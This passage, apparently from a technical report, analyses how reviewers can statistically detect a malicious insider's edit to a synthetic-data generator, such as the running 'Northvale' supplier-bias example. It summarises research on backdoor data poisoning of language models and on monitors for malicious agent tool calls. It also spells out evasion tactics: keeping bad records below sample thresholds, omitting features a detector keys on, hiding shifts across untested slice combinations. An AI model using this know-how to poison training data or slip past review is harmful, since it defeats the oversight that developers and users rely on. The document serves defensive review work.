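Each of these tests first reduces a text to something simpler, such as an embedding, a count of matching positions or a toxicity score, so it can't detect differences that the reduction discards.

The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues can miss a reversal in meaning because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose half of the old version's answers are "Northvale is reliable" and half are "Eastmere is unreliable", while half of the new version's are "Northvale is unreliable" and half are "Eastmere is reliable". If each word is a single token, every token is as common at every position as before, so MMD² is zero even though the advice has reversed. Comparing embeddings can also miss a change in advice, because two long answers that differ only in the recommended supplier will probably have very similar embeddings.

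A test that finds no difference does not show that the outputs are the same. The company Together passed every test by Gao and colleagues, although it had disclosed that it used compressed models. Rauba and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which compares the similarity among the original answers with the similarity between original and altered answers. They asked models a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. With GPT-4, the test found no significant change for any of four medical roles, as they had expected, but it also missed two of the four unrelated roles, "child" and "robot from the future". The sample may have been too small, or the embedding may have lost the difference, and the p-value alone can't distinguish these explanations.

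One remedy is to use several representations. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measured many simple features of each text, such as emotional tone and vocabulary variety. They were partly concerned about attacks that shift the overall sentiment of a model's answers while each answer looks normal. For each feature they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions (the share of texts that score below each value). They collected 2,000 fictional reviews from each of five OpenAI models, along with 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets, and found that such features could distinguish the models.

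Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, a harmless edit would fail at least one test about 64% of the time. Dima and colleagues describe two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 features each p-value would have to fall below 0.25% to count as a failure. Fisher's method combines all the p-values into one, but it assumes that the tests are independent. Text features often are not independent. For example, vocabulary measures are sensitive to the length of a text.

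### When a harmless edit fails the test

A large enough sample will also expose differences nobody cares about. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?", then repeated the question with the initials written "R.A." Across 168,700 answers to each version, the share of "yes" rose from 87.0% to 94.8%. (One caption ends the second question with "a great man", so the full stops may not be the only cause.) An ordinary test correctly detects that the answers differ, but the result is useless for judging the edit because the two questions mean the same thing to most readers.

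They solve this by changing the null hypothesis. The usual one is that the new wording gives exactly the same distribution of answers as the old. They instead use a composite null hypothesis, which is that the new wording behaves like some member of a family of harmless rewordings. The tester writes the family, samples some of its members, and estimates each one's share of "yes" answers. The test statistic is the gap between the new wording's share and the closest share in the family, and the test reports a difference only if this gap exceeds a threshold.

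For the Fisher question, the family varied his title, the form of his name and a few other words. The test then mostly accepted the added full stops but detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". The test needs a lot of data because, with many rewordings, one poor estimate can land close to the new wording by chance and hide a real change. In one run with a budget of 5 million answers, the procedure selected 26 rewordings with about 192,000 answers each and a threshold of 8.5 points. Generating all the answers for the experiment took about 100 hours on one high-end processor and cost about $200. The method so far handles only yes-or-no answers, and its guarantees assume that the shares are spread evenly over a range, but in the team's own data they are not.

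A reviewer could still borrow the idea by having someone other than the edit's author write twenty ordinary requests for brevity, then measuring how often the generator recommends Northvale under each. If the rates all fall between 19% and 22%, a submitted wording that produces 30% stands out, even though all the wordings shorten the answers. This would probably catch an insider who had searched through fifty wordings for the most favourable one. But if one of the twenty happens to produce 29%, the insider's edit passes, because one close match is enough.

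### Reading the outputs in a graph or a list

A test can show that two sets of outputs differ, but it doesn't describe the difference, so someone still has to look at the texts. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a visualization helps with this. Its tool merges many outputs into one graph, in which each output is a path and the paths overlap where outputs share phrases. In three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people used either the graph or a plain list. They were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more diverse, but more accurate with the list when finding specific differences between two sets or understanding a single set.

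Reif and colleagues recommend using both a graph and a list, and think the graph works best for short outputs with similar structures. Nobody in these studies was looking for a deliberately hidden change. A graph might quickly show that an edit had made a generator repetitive, but a list is better suited to looking for a specific difference, such as a favoured supplier. Both displays can show only changes that are present in the sample.

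### Why rare changes disappear in the whole

Suppose an edit alters a fraction *e* of outputs and leaves the rest as they were. Every kernel of this kind corresponds to a way of turning an output into a vector, a list of numbers, and MMD² is the squared distance between the two versions' average vectors. Let *s* be the average vector of the outputs that the edit replaces and *r* the average vector of their replacements. The unaltered outputs contribute equally to both versions' averages, so the averages differ by *e*(*r* − *s*), and therefore:

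MMD² = *e*² ‖*r* − *s*‖²

If a change alters a fraction *e* of outputs, MMD² is proportional to *e*², so altering a tenth as many outputs makes it a hundred times smaller. With *N* outputs from each version, chance alone produces estimates of MMD² whose typical size is proportional to 1/*N*. Detecting the change therefore requires a sample size that grows roughly as 1/*e*².

Gao and colleagues needed about 250 outputs per version to get 77% power against changes that affected the whole model. If the altered outputs differ from the originals about as much as theirs did, the sample grows like this:

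| Share of outputs altered | Outputs needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 250 |
| 10% | 25,000 |
| 1% | 2.5 million |
| 0.05% | 1 billion |

The last row is the Northvale edit, which changes a net 500 records in a million. Detecting it with a test of this kind would take roughly a thousand times as many records as the whole batch contains.

Comparing outputs input by input, as Gao and colleagues do, has the same problem. If the edit alters all the outputs for a fraction *e* of inputs and none for the others, the average MMD² is proportional to *e*. With a fixed number of outputs per input, the noise in that average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so the required sample still grows as 1/*e*².

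A classifier does no better, because when an edit alters a fraction *e* of outputs, no classifier can be right more than 50% + *e*/2 of the time. For Northvale, that limit is 50.025%. Even with the best possible rule, a reviewer would need to classify about 25 million outputs to have 80% power to distinguish that accuracy from guessing.

Among supplier requests alone, the same edit alters 10% of answers. That is 200 times the overall share, so the required sample is 40,000 times smaller, falling from 25 million outputs to the 620 in the earlier example. Counting only one named event, such as a recommendation of Northvale, also helps, because the rest of the text no longer adds noise. Both shortcuts require the reviewer to guess where the change might be.

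## How many outputs to sample for rare changes

A reviewer can recognise some bad records without comparing the two versions, such as an answer that tells the user to run a malicious command. The reviewer then needs to see only one such record, which takes far fewer outputs than the tests in the previous section.

### The chance of seeing at least one

Suppose a fraction *p* of the new version's outputs is bad. A random output is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad record, that probability has to be 5%, which gives:

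*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. If an edit would put 250 bad records into a batch of 1,000,000, then *p* is 0.025% and the reviewer needs about 12,000 outputs. A sample of that size contains three bad records on average. A sample of 4,000 contains one on average but has only a 63% chance of containing any, because some samples contain several and others none.

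A reviewer who checks 12,000 outputs and finds no bad records can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of 0.025% or more. If 100 in a million records are bad, a sample of that size will contain none of them 30% of the time, and if 50 are bad, 55% of the time. An insider who knows the sample size can keep the number of bad records that low to reduce the chance of detection.

A clean sample also limits only the rate of bad records, not the total. If the generator writes ten million records, the same result is compatible with nearly 2,500 bad ones. To lower that limit to 250, the reviewer would have to check 120,000 outputs and find no bad ones. The required sample is 3/250, or 1.2%, of everything the generator will write under the approved edit, so a dataset of a billion records would require 12 million outputs.

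The rule assumes that the old version never produces such records. If it occasionally does, finding one in the new version's output shows that the generator has a problem but not that the edit caused it, so the reviewer has to compare how often each version produces them.

### When the detector makes mistakes

A person would need 100 hours to read 12,000 outputs at thirty seconds each, so a program will usually check them first. If the program recognises only half of the bad outputs, the rate of recognisable bad outputs is *p*/2, and the required sample doubles to about 24,000.

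Suppose the program also flags 0.1% of harmless records by mistake. The 24,000 outputs contain about 6 bad records, and the program flags 3 of them along with 24 harmless ones. These 27 flags are no evidence against the edit, because a harmless edit would produce 24 on average and could easily produce 30. Someone therefore has to examine every flagged record. That takes about 15 minutes, but it would take ten hours if the program flagged 5% of harmless records.

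A second, slower program can shorten the list of flagged outputs. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for tool calls, the commands that an AI agent sends to other software. A small classifier caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. When a language model read the conversation behind the most serious flags and cleared those the user's request justified, the false-alarm rate fell to 1.73% and the monitor still caught every malicious call. On 24,000 outputs, that would cut false flags from about 3,900 to 415. But every malicious call in the test used the same command, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other attacks.

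Doubling the sample makes up for missed records only if the misses are random. If the program recognises every bad record that contains a web link and none that doesn't, an insider who can test against it will leave out the link, and the program will miss every bad record however large the sample is.

### A shift in something that already happens

In the Northvale example, the edit raises the share of records that recommend Northvale from 0.10% to 0.15%. No single record is bad, so the reviewer has to compare two proportions.

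Call the old and new shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and suppose the reviewer takes separate random samples of *n* outputs from each version. The difference between the two observed shares has this standard error:

SE = √( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* )

When nothing has changed, chance produces a gap larger than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, 5% of the time, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate sets its threshold there. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because an estimate falls further than that below its true value only 20% of the time. Setting *p*₂ − *p*₁ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

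*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% takes about 78,000 outputs from each version. If the same 500 extra records instead recommended a firm that the old version had never named, a sample of 6,000 outputs would very probably contain one. Existing recommendations make new ones much harder to notice. Detecting a smaller rise, from 0.10% to 0.125%, takes about 282,000 outputs from each version.

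Running both versions on the same inputs reduces the required sample from 78,000 to about 60,000, if each version's chance of naming Northvale is the same for every supplier request. A reviewer who already suspects supplier requests and samples only those needs about 290.

Counting flags without reading them requires a larger sample. With the imperfect program above, 250 bad records in a million raise the share of flagged outputs from 0.1% to about 0.112%. By the formula, detecting that rise from the counts alone would take more than a million outputs from each version.

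### How few bad records matter

The right sample size depends on how many bad records it takes to do harm. The figure of 250 documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text, with the largest getting more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through that text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

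The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Adding clean data gave little protection, at least against this simple behaviour.

Generators often write data for post-training, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to the reviewer's problem. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, this took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example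 changes the model, mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate reduced the required number from 90 to 20.

These backdoors were also fragile. Training on about 100 further examples of German questions answered in English reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviours need more data.

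In work from 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to add a hidden malicious tool call when a trigger appeared, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reliably produced the behaviour, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, four runs on the same mix of data, differing only in their random seed, had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

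In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a simpler behaviour took far fewer examples. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 made a model comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. A later round of training on clean preference data removed the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more complex backdoor could survive if they poisoned only the pretraining data and then used clean data to turn the models into agents. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% of prompts with another. That 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained only about 420,000. Some attacks still succeeded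 at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

For post-training data, then, the published thresholds run from about 50 examples to about 1,000, depending on the behaviour, the training settings and what comes afterwards. In a batch of a million records, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes these samples:

| Bad records in a million | Outputs needed if the detector recognises all bad records | Outputs needed if it recognises half |
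|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 90 | 33,000 | 67,000 |
| 250 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 750 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

If the model trains on the synthetic data last, no later training will weaken a backdoor, so the reviewer should plan for the top rows.

These thresholds apply to behaviours with a trigger. The Northvale records have no trigger and appear alongside thousands of other supplier recommendations. A model trained on them probably learns roughly what share of the recommendations name the firm, in which case that share matters more than the number of Northvale records.

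### Estimating rare outputs more cheaply

Plain sampling is the simplest way to estimate a rate, but it becomes imprecise when the event is rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour based on a random sample of real traffic. These forecasts were better than ones based on deliberately difficult prompts for 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. They did not clearly beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because they were better in 11 of 20 categories but had no lower average error.

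Importance sampling needs fewer outputs because it draws them from a model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make such a model by steering, which means adding a vector to the original model's internal activations while it writes. A judge marks each answer *x* as harmful (*h* = 1) or not (*h* = 0), and the estimate from *k* answers is:

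estimated rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the steered model would. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the steered model once in 10. Among 500 steered answers, about 50 are harmful, and their average weight is 1/1,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. 500 answers sampled from the original model would most likely have included no harmful ones.

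Angell and colleagues tested this on five models and 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples per request but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It also estimates the rate for one input at a time, and that rate can be very sensitive to wording. For one request, Phi-4's rate of harmful answers was about one in a million, but a paraphrase raised it to 19%. A reviewer who studied a few inputs closely could easily miss an edit that affects slightly different inputs but not those.

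Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two kinds of method for estimating how often random inputs make a model choose a particular token. One kind, such as importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects the estimate for that search. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activations. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns *n* activations into *n*² artificial ones but assumes the two parts are independent.

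Wu and Hilton's scores favoured the search, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a reviewer would not have. Without that adjustment, the search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, while the extrapolation overestimated the rarest events. A false zero is the more dangerous mistake in a review because it looks like a clean result. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually less biased, but they tested it only on single tokens and on models with one to four layers. The models were so small because checking the estimates had taken more than four billion random inputs.

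Other methods approach a rare event in steps. To estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers, a tester can keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers and make small changes to them. The tester then drops any changed prompts whose answers fall below the previous cut-off, keeps the tenth of the rest with the longest answers, and repeats the process. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the rates of overlong and repetitive answers this way, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to model weights. However, their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, as length does, so it can't use a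 yes-or-no result such as whether an answer names Northvale. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also search step by step, but among possible answers rather than prompts. According to Angell and colleagues, that paper's experiments measured the readability of children's stories, not harmful behaviour.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad output for each query in a test set, fit a curve to the highest probabilities, and extend it to the much larger number of queries expected after release. This predicted the frequency of behaviours that had not appeared in the test set. The forecast assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones and that the curve continues smoothly. An insider could break the second assumption with an edit that greatly changes the outputs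 for a few inputs and has no effect on the rest.

Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on a generator edit. Importance sampling looks the most useful, since a developer usually has the weights of the models in its generator. It can check for a suspected change with fewer samples, but it is unlikely to reveal an unsuspected one, because the reviewer has to choose a behaviour to steer towards.

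### Sampling in stages

A reviewer looking for a recognisable bad record can stop at the first one. If 250 outputs in a million are bad, this takes about 3,800 outputs on average, but a harmless edit always takes the full 12,000. Checking after every output doesn't add false alarms, because a person confirms that the record is bad.

When the reviewer is comparing rates, though, testing more than once does raise the overall false-alarm rate. Testing halfway through and again at the end, with a 5% threshold each time, raises it to about 8%. Five evenly spaced tests raise it to about 14%.

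Stricter thresholds correct for this. With two looks, requiring a p-value below 2.9% each time brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%, but keeping 80% power then takes up to 87,000 outputs per version instead of 78,000. The reviewer can instead require a p-value below 0.5% at the halfway point and below 4.8% at the end, which adds less than 1% to the full sample. If Northvale's true share has risen from 0.10% to 0.15%, this second plan stops early in about 21% of reviews, compared with 46% for the equal thresholds. The second plan is still probably better, because most edits are harmless and will need the full sample under either plan.

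Sampling in stages also lets the reviewer search for changes first and test them later. A comparison of 10,000 outputs from each version might show that Northvale's share has risen, but with thousands of company names, some shares will rise by chance. The reviewer should therefore draw new outputs and test only Northvale on those, because the first outputs would show the same rise even if it were due to chance.

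The edit's author can exploit repetition too. A test with 80% power misses a harmful edit one time in five, so a harmful edit submitted three times has a 49% chance of passing at least once. Reviewers should keep the results of every failed submission and count them when they evaluate a similar edit.

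## Comparing subsets of inputs instead of overall averages

A reviewer can often catch a targeted shift with a far smaller sample by comparing the two versions on one subset of inputs. About 290 supplier requests are enough to detect Northvale's rise from 20% to 30%, but a reviewer who samples inputs at random has to run about 58,000 through each version to get that many. Searching the seed inputs for supplier requests first reduces that number to about 290. The search takes little compute because a small classifier can label millions of inputs without running the generator.

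Detecting a change in the overall average takes even more outputs when the event is also common outside the affected subset. If news summaries and product lists also mention Northvale, perhaps 1% of all outputs name the firm before the edit and 1.05% after it. By the two-proportion formula, detecting the same 500 extra records then takes about 637,000 outputs from each version.

### Slices that move in opposite directions

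Suppose that half of the 5,000 supplier requests come from purchasing departments and half from private customers. The old version recommends Northvale on 20% of the requests in each group. An edit raises the rate to 30% for purchasing departments and lowers it to 10% for private customers. Northvale's recommendations rise from 500 to 750 in the first group and fall from 500 to 250 in the second, so the total is still 1,000. Because the overall rate is unchanged, comparing overall rates would not reveal the edit, however large the sample. An insider whose friends at Northvale sell mainly to companies would gain from this edit, and might include the fall among private customers only to hide the rise among purchasing departments.

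Real updates can behave this way by accident. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to label online comments as toxic or not. One model update raised accuracy by 11.8 points on general web comments, averaged over four prompts, but lowered it by 16.8 points on discussions from the software site GitHub. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each kind of comment would have fallen by only 2.5 points.

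*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a coding agent that fixes reported bugs. A revised prompt raised the share of bugs fixed from 37.8% to 62.4%, but the agent did worse on 12 of 60 slices. That count is probably too high, because each slice held only 5 to 17 bugs and one extra failure was enough to count as worse. Muse and colleagues had also built the slices to group bugs that the agent nearly always fixed, or nearly always failed to fix, with the old prompt. A slice with a perfect record can only stay the same or get worse, so some slices might have looked worse even if the old prompt had simply been run again.

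### When only the mix of topics changes

An edit can also move the average just by changing the mix of inputs, as in the trade-forum example. Suppose an edit adds a source of business queries, so that supplier requests rise from 0.5% to 0.75% of inputs. Northvale's share of all records then rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, as it did under the edit that asked for shorter answers, but its share within supplier requests is still 20%.

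The reviewer can separate the two causes. Let *w* be a slice's share of the inputs and *r* the rate of Northvale recommendations within it, with a prime (′) for the new version. Then:

change in the overall rate = Σ (*w*′ − *w*) *r* + Σ *w*′ (*r*′ − *r*)

The first sum measures the effect of the new mix, and the second measures the effect of new behaviour within slices. For the added source, the first sum is 0.25% × 20%, or 0.05 points, and the second is zero. For the brevity edit, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.5% × 10 points, which is also 0.05 points.

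Changes can cancel out in the overall average. If an edit raises Northvale's rate on supplier requests to 30% but also drops a source of queries, so that supplier requests fall to a third of a percent of inputs, Northvale's overall share stays at 0.10%.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split to explain why a classifier gets worse in a new setting. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a variant that compares behaviour on a shared set of inputs, which helps when some kinds of input are rare in one of the two settings.

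A change in the mix of inputs alone can still be harmful, because a model trained on the new data is trained on 500 more Northvale recommendations per million records. How much of a difference is attributed to the mix, rather than to the generator's behaviour, also depends on how finely the reviewer slices the inputs. In the trade-forum example, the generator would appear to behave differently on the supplier slice, when only the share of packaging requests within that slice had changed.

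### The cost of testing many slices

A reviewer who doesn't know which slice to suspect has to test many of them. With 200 slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless edit produces about 10 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each slice to 0.025%. If the reviewer still takes 290 outputs per slice, power against the Northvale shift then drops from 80% to about 19%. Restoring 80% power requires about 750 outputs per slice, or 150,000 from each version.

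The total can be lower than that because one output can count towards several slices at once, such as a topic, a language and a type of user. If the 200 slices come from dividing the inputs in four different ways, each into 50 equal groups, 37,500 outputs could cover them all. The required sample also grows slowly as tests are added. Checking 1,000 company names in every slice makes 200,000 tests, but for a firm with Northvale's rates, the sample needed per slice rises only from 750 to about 1,330.

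Drawing inputs slice by slice helps when some slices are small. A language that accounts for 0.05% of inputs would appear only about 75 times in a random sample of 150,000. If all the slices are the same size and the reviewer tests every one, drawing by slice doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed, because a random sample would fill the slices about equally.

Overlapping slices also make the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary, because their results tend to rise and fall together. A permutation test can account for this if it divides each slice's gap by its standard error and uses the largest result as the test statistic. The edit fails if the statistic from the real labels exceeds 95% of those from shuffled labels.

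### False discoveries and approval decisions

False-discovery-rate control limits something else, namely the expected share of false alarms among the slices that a test flags. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 200 slices and a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th smallest with *i* × 5% / 200.
3. Find the largest *i* for which the p-value is at or below that limit.
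4. Flag that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

The limit is 0.025% for the smallest p-value, as under Bonferroni, but 0.25% for the tenth smallest and 2.5% for the hundredth. If an edit changes only one slice, the procedure is hardly more powerful than Bonferroni. If it changes a hundred, the procedure finds many more of them than Bonferroni does, but also flags two or three unchanged slices.

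Benjamini–Hochberg suits an edit with a broad declared change, where somebody will retest every flagged slice on fresh inputs and ask the author to explain any that are still flagged. Bonferroni or the permutation test is better when a single flagged slice is enough to block the edit. *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments* (2021) warns that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only under restrictive assumptions about how the tests depend on each other. Overlapping slices may violate those assumptions, which Bonferroni does not need.

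### Sharing information between slices

Small slices give noisy estimates. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), on health data, notes that estimating each group separately can exaggerate the differences between them. A hierarchical model reduces this problem by pulling each slice's estimate towards the average of all slices. If *d* is the observed change in a slice, σ² its sampling variance, μ the average change across slices and ω² the variance of the true changes, the adjusted estimate is:

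μ + (*d* − μ) × ω² / (ω² + σ²)

Shrinkage models move the estimates for noisier slices closer to the average. Clinical researchers use these models to check whether a treatment works consistently across perhaps 10 to 30 groups of patients, according to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026).

This shrinkage can be dangerous in an approval decision. Suppose the edit moves supplier requests by 10 points and leaves the other 199 slices alone. The true changes then average 0.05 points, with a variance of only 0.5. With 290 outputs per version, the sampling variance for supplier requests is about 12.8, so the model shrinks an observed rise of 10 points to about 0.4. Even if the reviewer runs all 5,000 supplier requests, the adjusted estimate is only about 4 points. The model assumes that slices mostly change alike, which an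 insider's edit is designed to violate.

Some hierarchical models limit this shrinkage. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) lists one that pools less when groups differ a lot, and another that sorts groups into clusters and pools only within each cluster. But one odd slice in 200 barely raises the overall variation, so the first model would probably still shrink that slice's result toward the average. Hierarchical models are better for estimating a declared change, such as how much shorter the answers become in each of forty languages. The reviewer should use the unadjusted figures to look for undeclared changes.

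### Choosing the slices

A reviewer can start by slicing inputs by topic, language and type of user, because a classifier can usually identify these from the input. Named entities, such as companies or politicians mentioned in a request, give narrower slices. A reviewer can also slice by pipeline stage, for example by the template or source document used to generate each record, or use software to group inputs with similar embeddings.

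Broad slices can make a change harder to detect. If the closest slice is "business advice", and only a tenth of its inputs are supplier requests, the edit may raise Northvale's rate there from 2% to 3%. Detecting that takes about 3,800 outputs from each version instead of 290. Slices that are too narrow have too few inputs, so the reviewer has to write more. One compromise is a tree of slices, with broad ones at the top and narrow ones below. *EvalTree* (2025) builds such a tree automatically from the skills that a benchmark tests, and scores a model at every branch.

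Defining slices by their inputs alone is safest. If a reviewer selects the supplier requests on which the old version did not name Northvale, the old version's rate on that slice is zero by construction, while a harmless new version's rate would be 20%. If a slice has to depend on the old version's outputs, the reviewer should define it with one run of the old version and compare the new version with a second run of the old version.

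A small first round of tests can help decide which slices to test further. Muse and colleagues ran the new version on one to four bugs per slice and used the agent's logs to rank the slices by how likely each was to have got worse. Across four changes, the ranking scored 8% to 49% better than a random order on a measure of how early it placed the worsened slices. But a reviewer would learn almost nothing about Northvale from four answers about suppliers, so this works best for large changes.

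### How well automatic slice discovery works

Slice-discovery algorithms look for groups of inputs that nobody named in advance. Most look for groups on which a classifier makes many mistakes. A generator has no set of correct outputs to check against, so the reviewer would have to search for inputs on which the two versions differ. The published success rates are therefore only indirect evidence of how well these algorithms would work on generators, and many come from image classifiers.

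*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) compared six slice-finding methods on image sets with known weak spots, such as waterbirds photographed on land. For each weak spot, a method's score was the share of the ten most typical images in its best-matching slice that belonged to the weak spot. The paper's own method scored 78% to 100%, and an earlier one, Domino, scored 41% to 86%. Plain clustering by embedding scored only 5% to 21%, which suggests that embedding clusters may be an unreliable way for reviewers to find weak spots.

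Even these scores overstate how useful the methods would be to a reviewer, who would have a list of candidates without knowing which was the best match. The ten most typical images are also the easiest to get right. Across all the images in Domino's best-matching slices, the share that belonged was between 2% and 58%. Konforti and colleagues' method did better on this measure too, but it needs a specially built classifier and labels for the concepts in each image.

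Singh and colleagues avoid testing hundreds of slices by using half the data to find the most suspicious subgroup and the other half to test only that subgroup. In simulations with 4,000 records per side for each half, their test detected a change of behaviour in a subgroup 56% of the time, against 6% for maximum mean discrepancy. For a change of mix, the figures were 94% and 46%. The test was less good at locating the change, recovering the true subgroup with 73.7% accuracy for a change of behaviour and 41.9% for a change of mix. The records had ten numerical variables, not free text, and the search was limited to subgroups above 5% of the data, which is ten times the share of supplier requests.

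In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) run the test closest to a prompt edit. Their method groups prompts by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two versions differ, and a second model uses that description to tell the versions apart on new prompts. The method keeps the descriptions that pass a statistical test, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controlling the false discovery rate at 5%. They tested the method by adding instructions that gave a model one of 36 personas. It identified the persona in every run, and on average in 65% of the groups about other subjects.

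A persona affects most of what a model writes, whereas the Northvale edit affects only one subset of the outputs. In 20 pairs of supplier answers, the old version would name Northvale about 4 times and the new one about 6. The model reading them would almost certainly describe the shorter answers rather than this difference, and it writes only one description per group. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare or adversarial failures.

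A discovered slice also needs checking before anyone acts on it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) points out that a model may do badly on the examples an algorithm has grouped together but not on the full set of inputs that match the group's description. A reviewer should describe the slice in words, collect all the inputs that match the description, and test a fresh sample of them.

### The subset nobody defined

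An insider who knows the list of slices can design an edit around it. Suppose the reviewer slices supplier requests by language and by size of buyer, and there are equal numbers of each combination. The edit changes Northvale's rates like this:

| | Large buyers | Small buyers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20% → 10% | 20% → 30% |
| German | 20% → 30% | 20% → 10% |

The rate is still 20% for English, German, large buyers and small buyers, so every slice on the list passes. Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination call this fairness gerrymandering. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy the rules for each separate group but break them for combinations of groups.

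Testing every slice is impractical because 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a slice can require, exclude or ignore, produce about 3.5 billion possible slices. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the worst one, although shortcuts do well on ordinary data. Attackers can exploit untested slices by poisoning training data. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues sharply reduced classifiers' accuracy on a chosen subgroup while leaving it much the same elsewhere.

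The natural response is for the reviewer to choose some slices at random after the author submits the edit, and keep them secret. Each slice has to contain related inputs, because a random subset dilutes the shift as much as the full set does. The reviewer could, for example, draw one input at random and add the 749 with the most similar embeddings. Nobody appears to have tested this on generator edits, but the estimated detection rates are encouraging. If supplier requests have similar embeddings, each group has a 0.5% chance of being drawn from them. With 200 groups, and 80% power in any group drawn from those requests, one review catches the edit about 55% of the time. Repeating the draw every month, and comparing against the version approved before the edit, raises that to about 96% after four months, though a harmless edit would by then have had up to a 19% chance of causing a false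 alarm.

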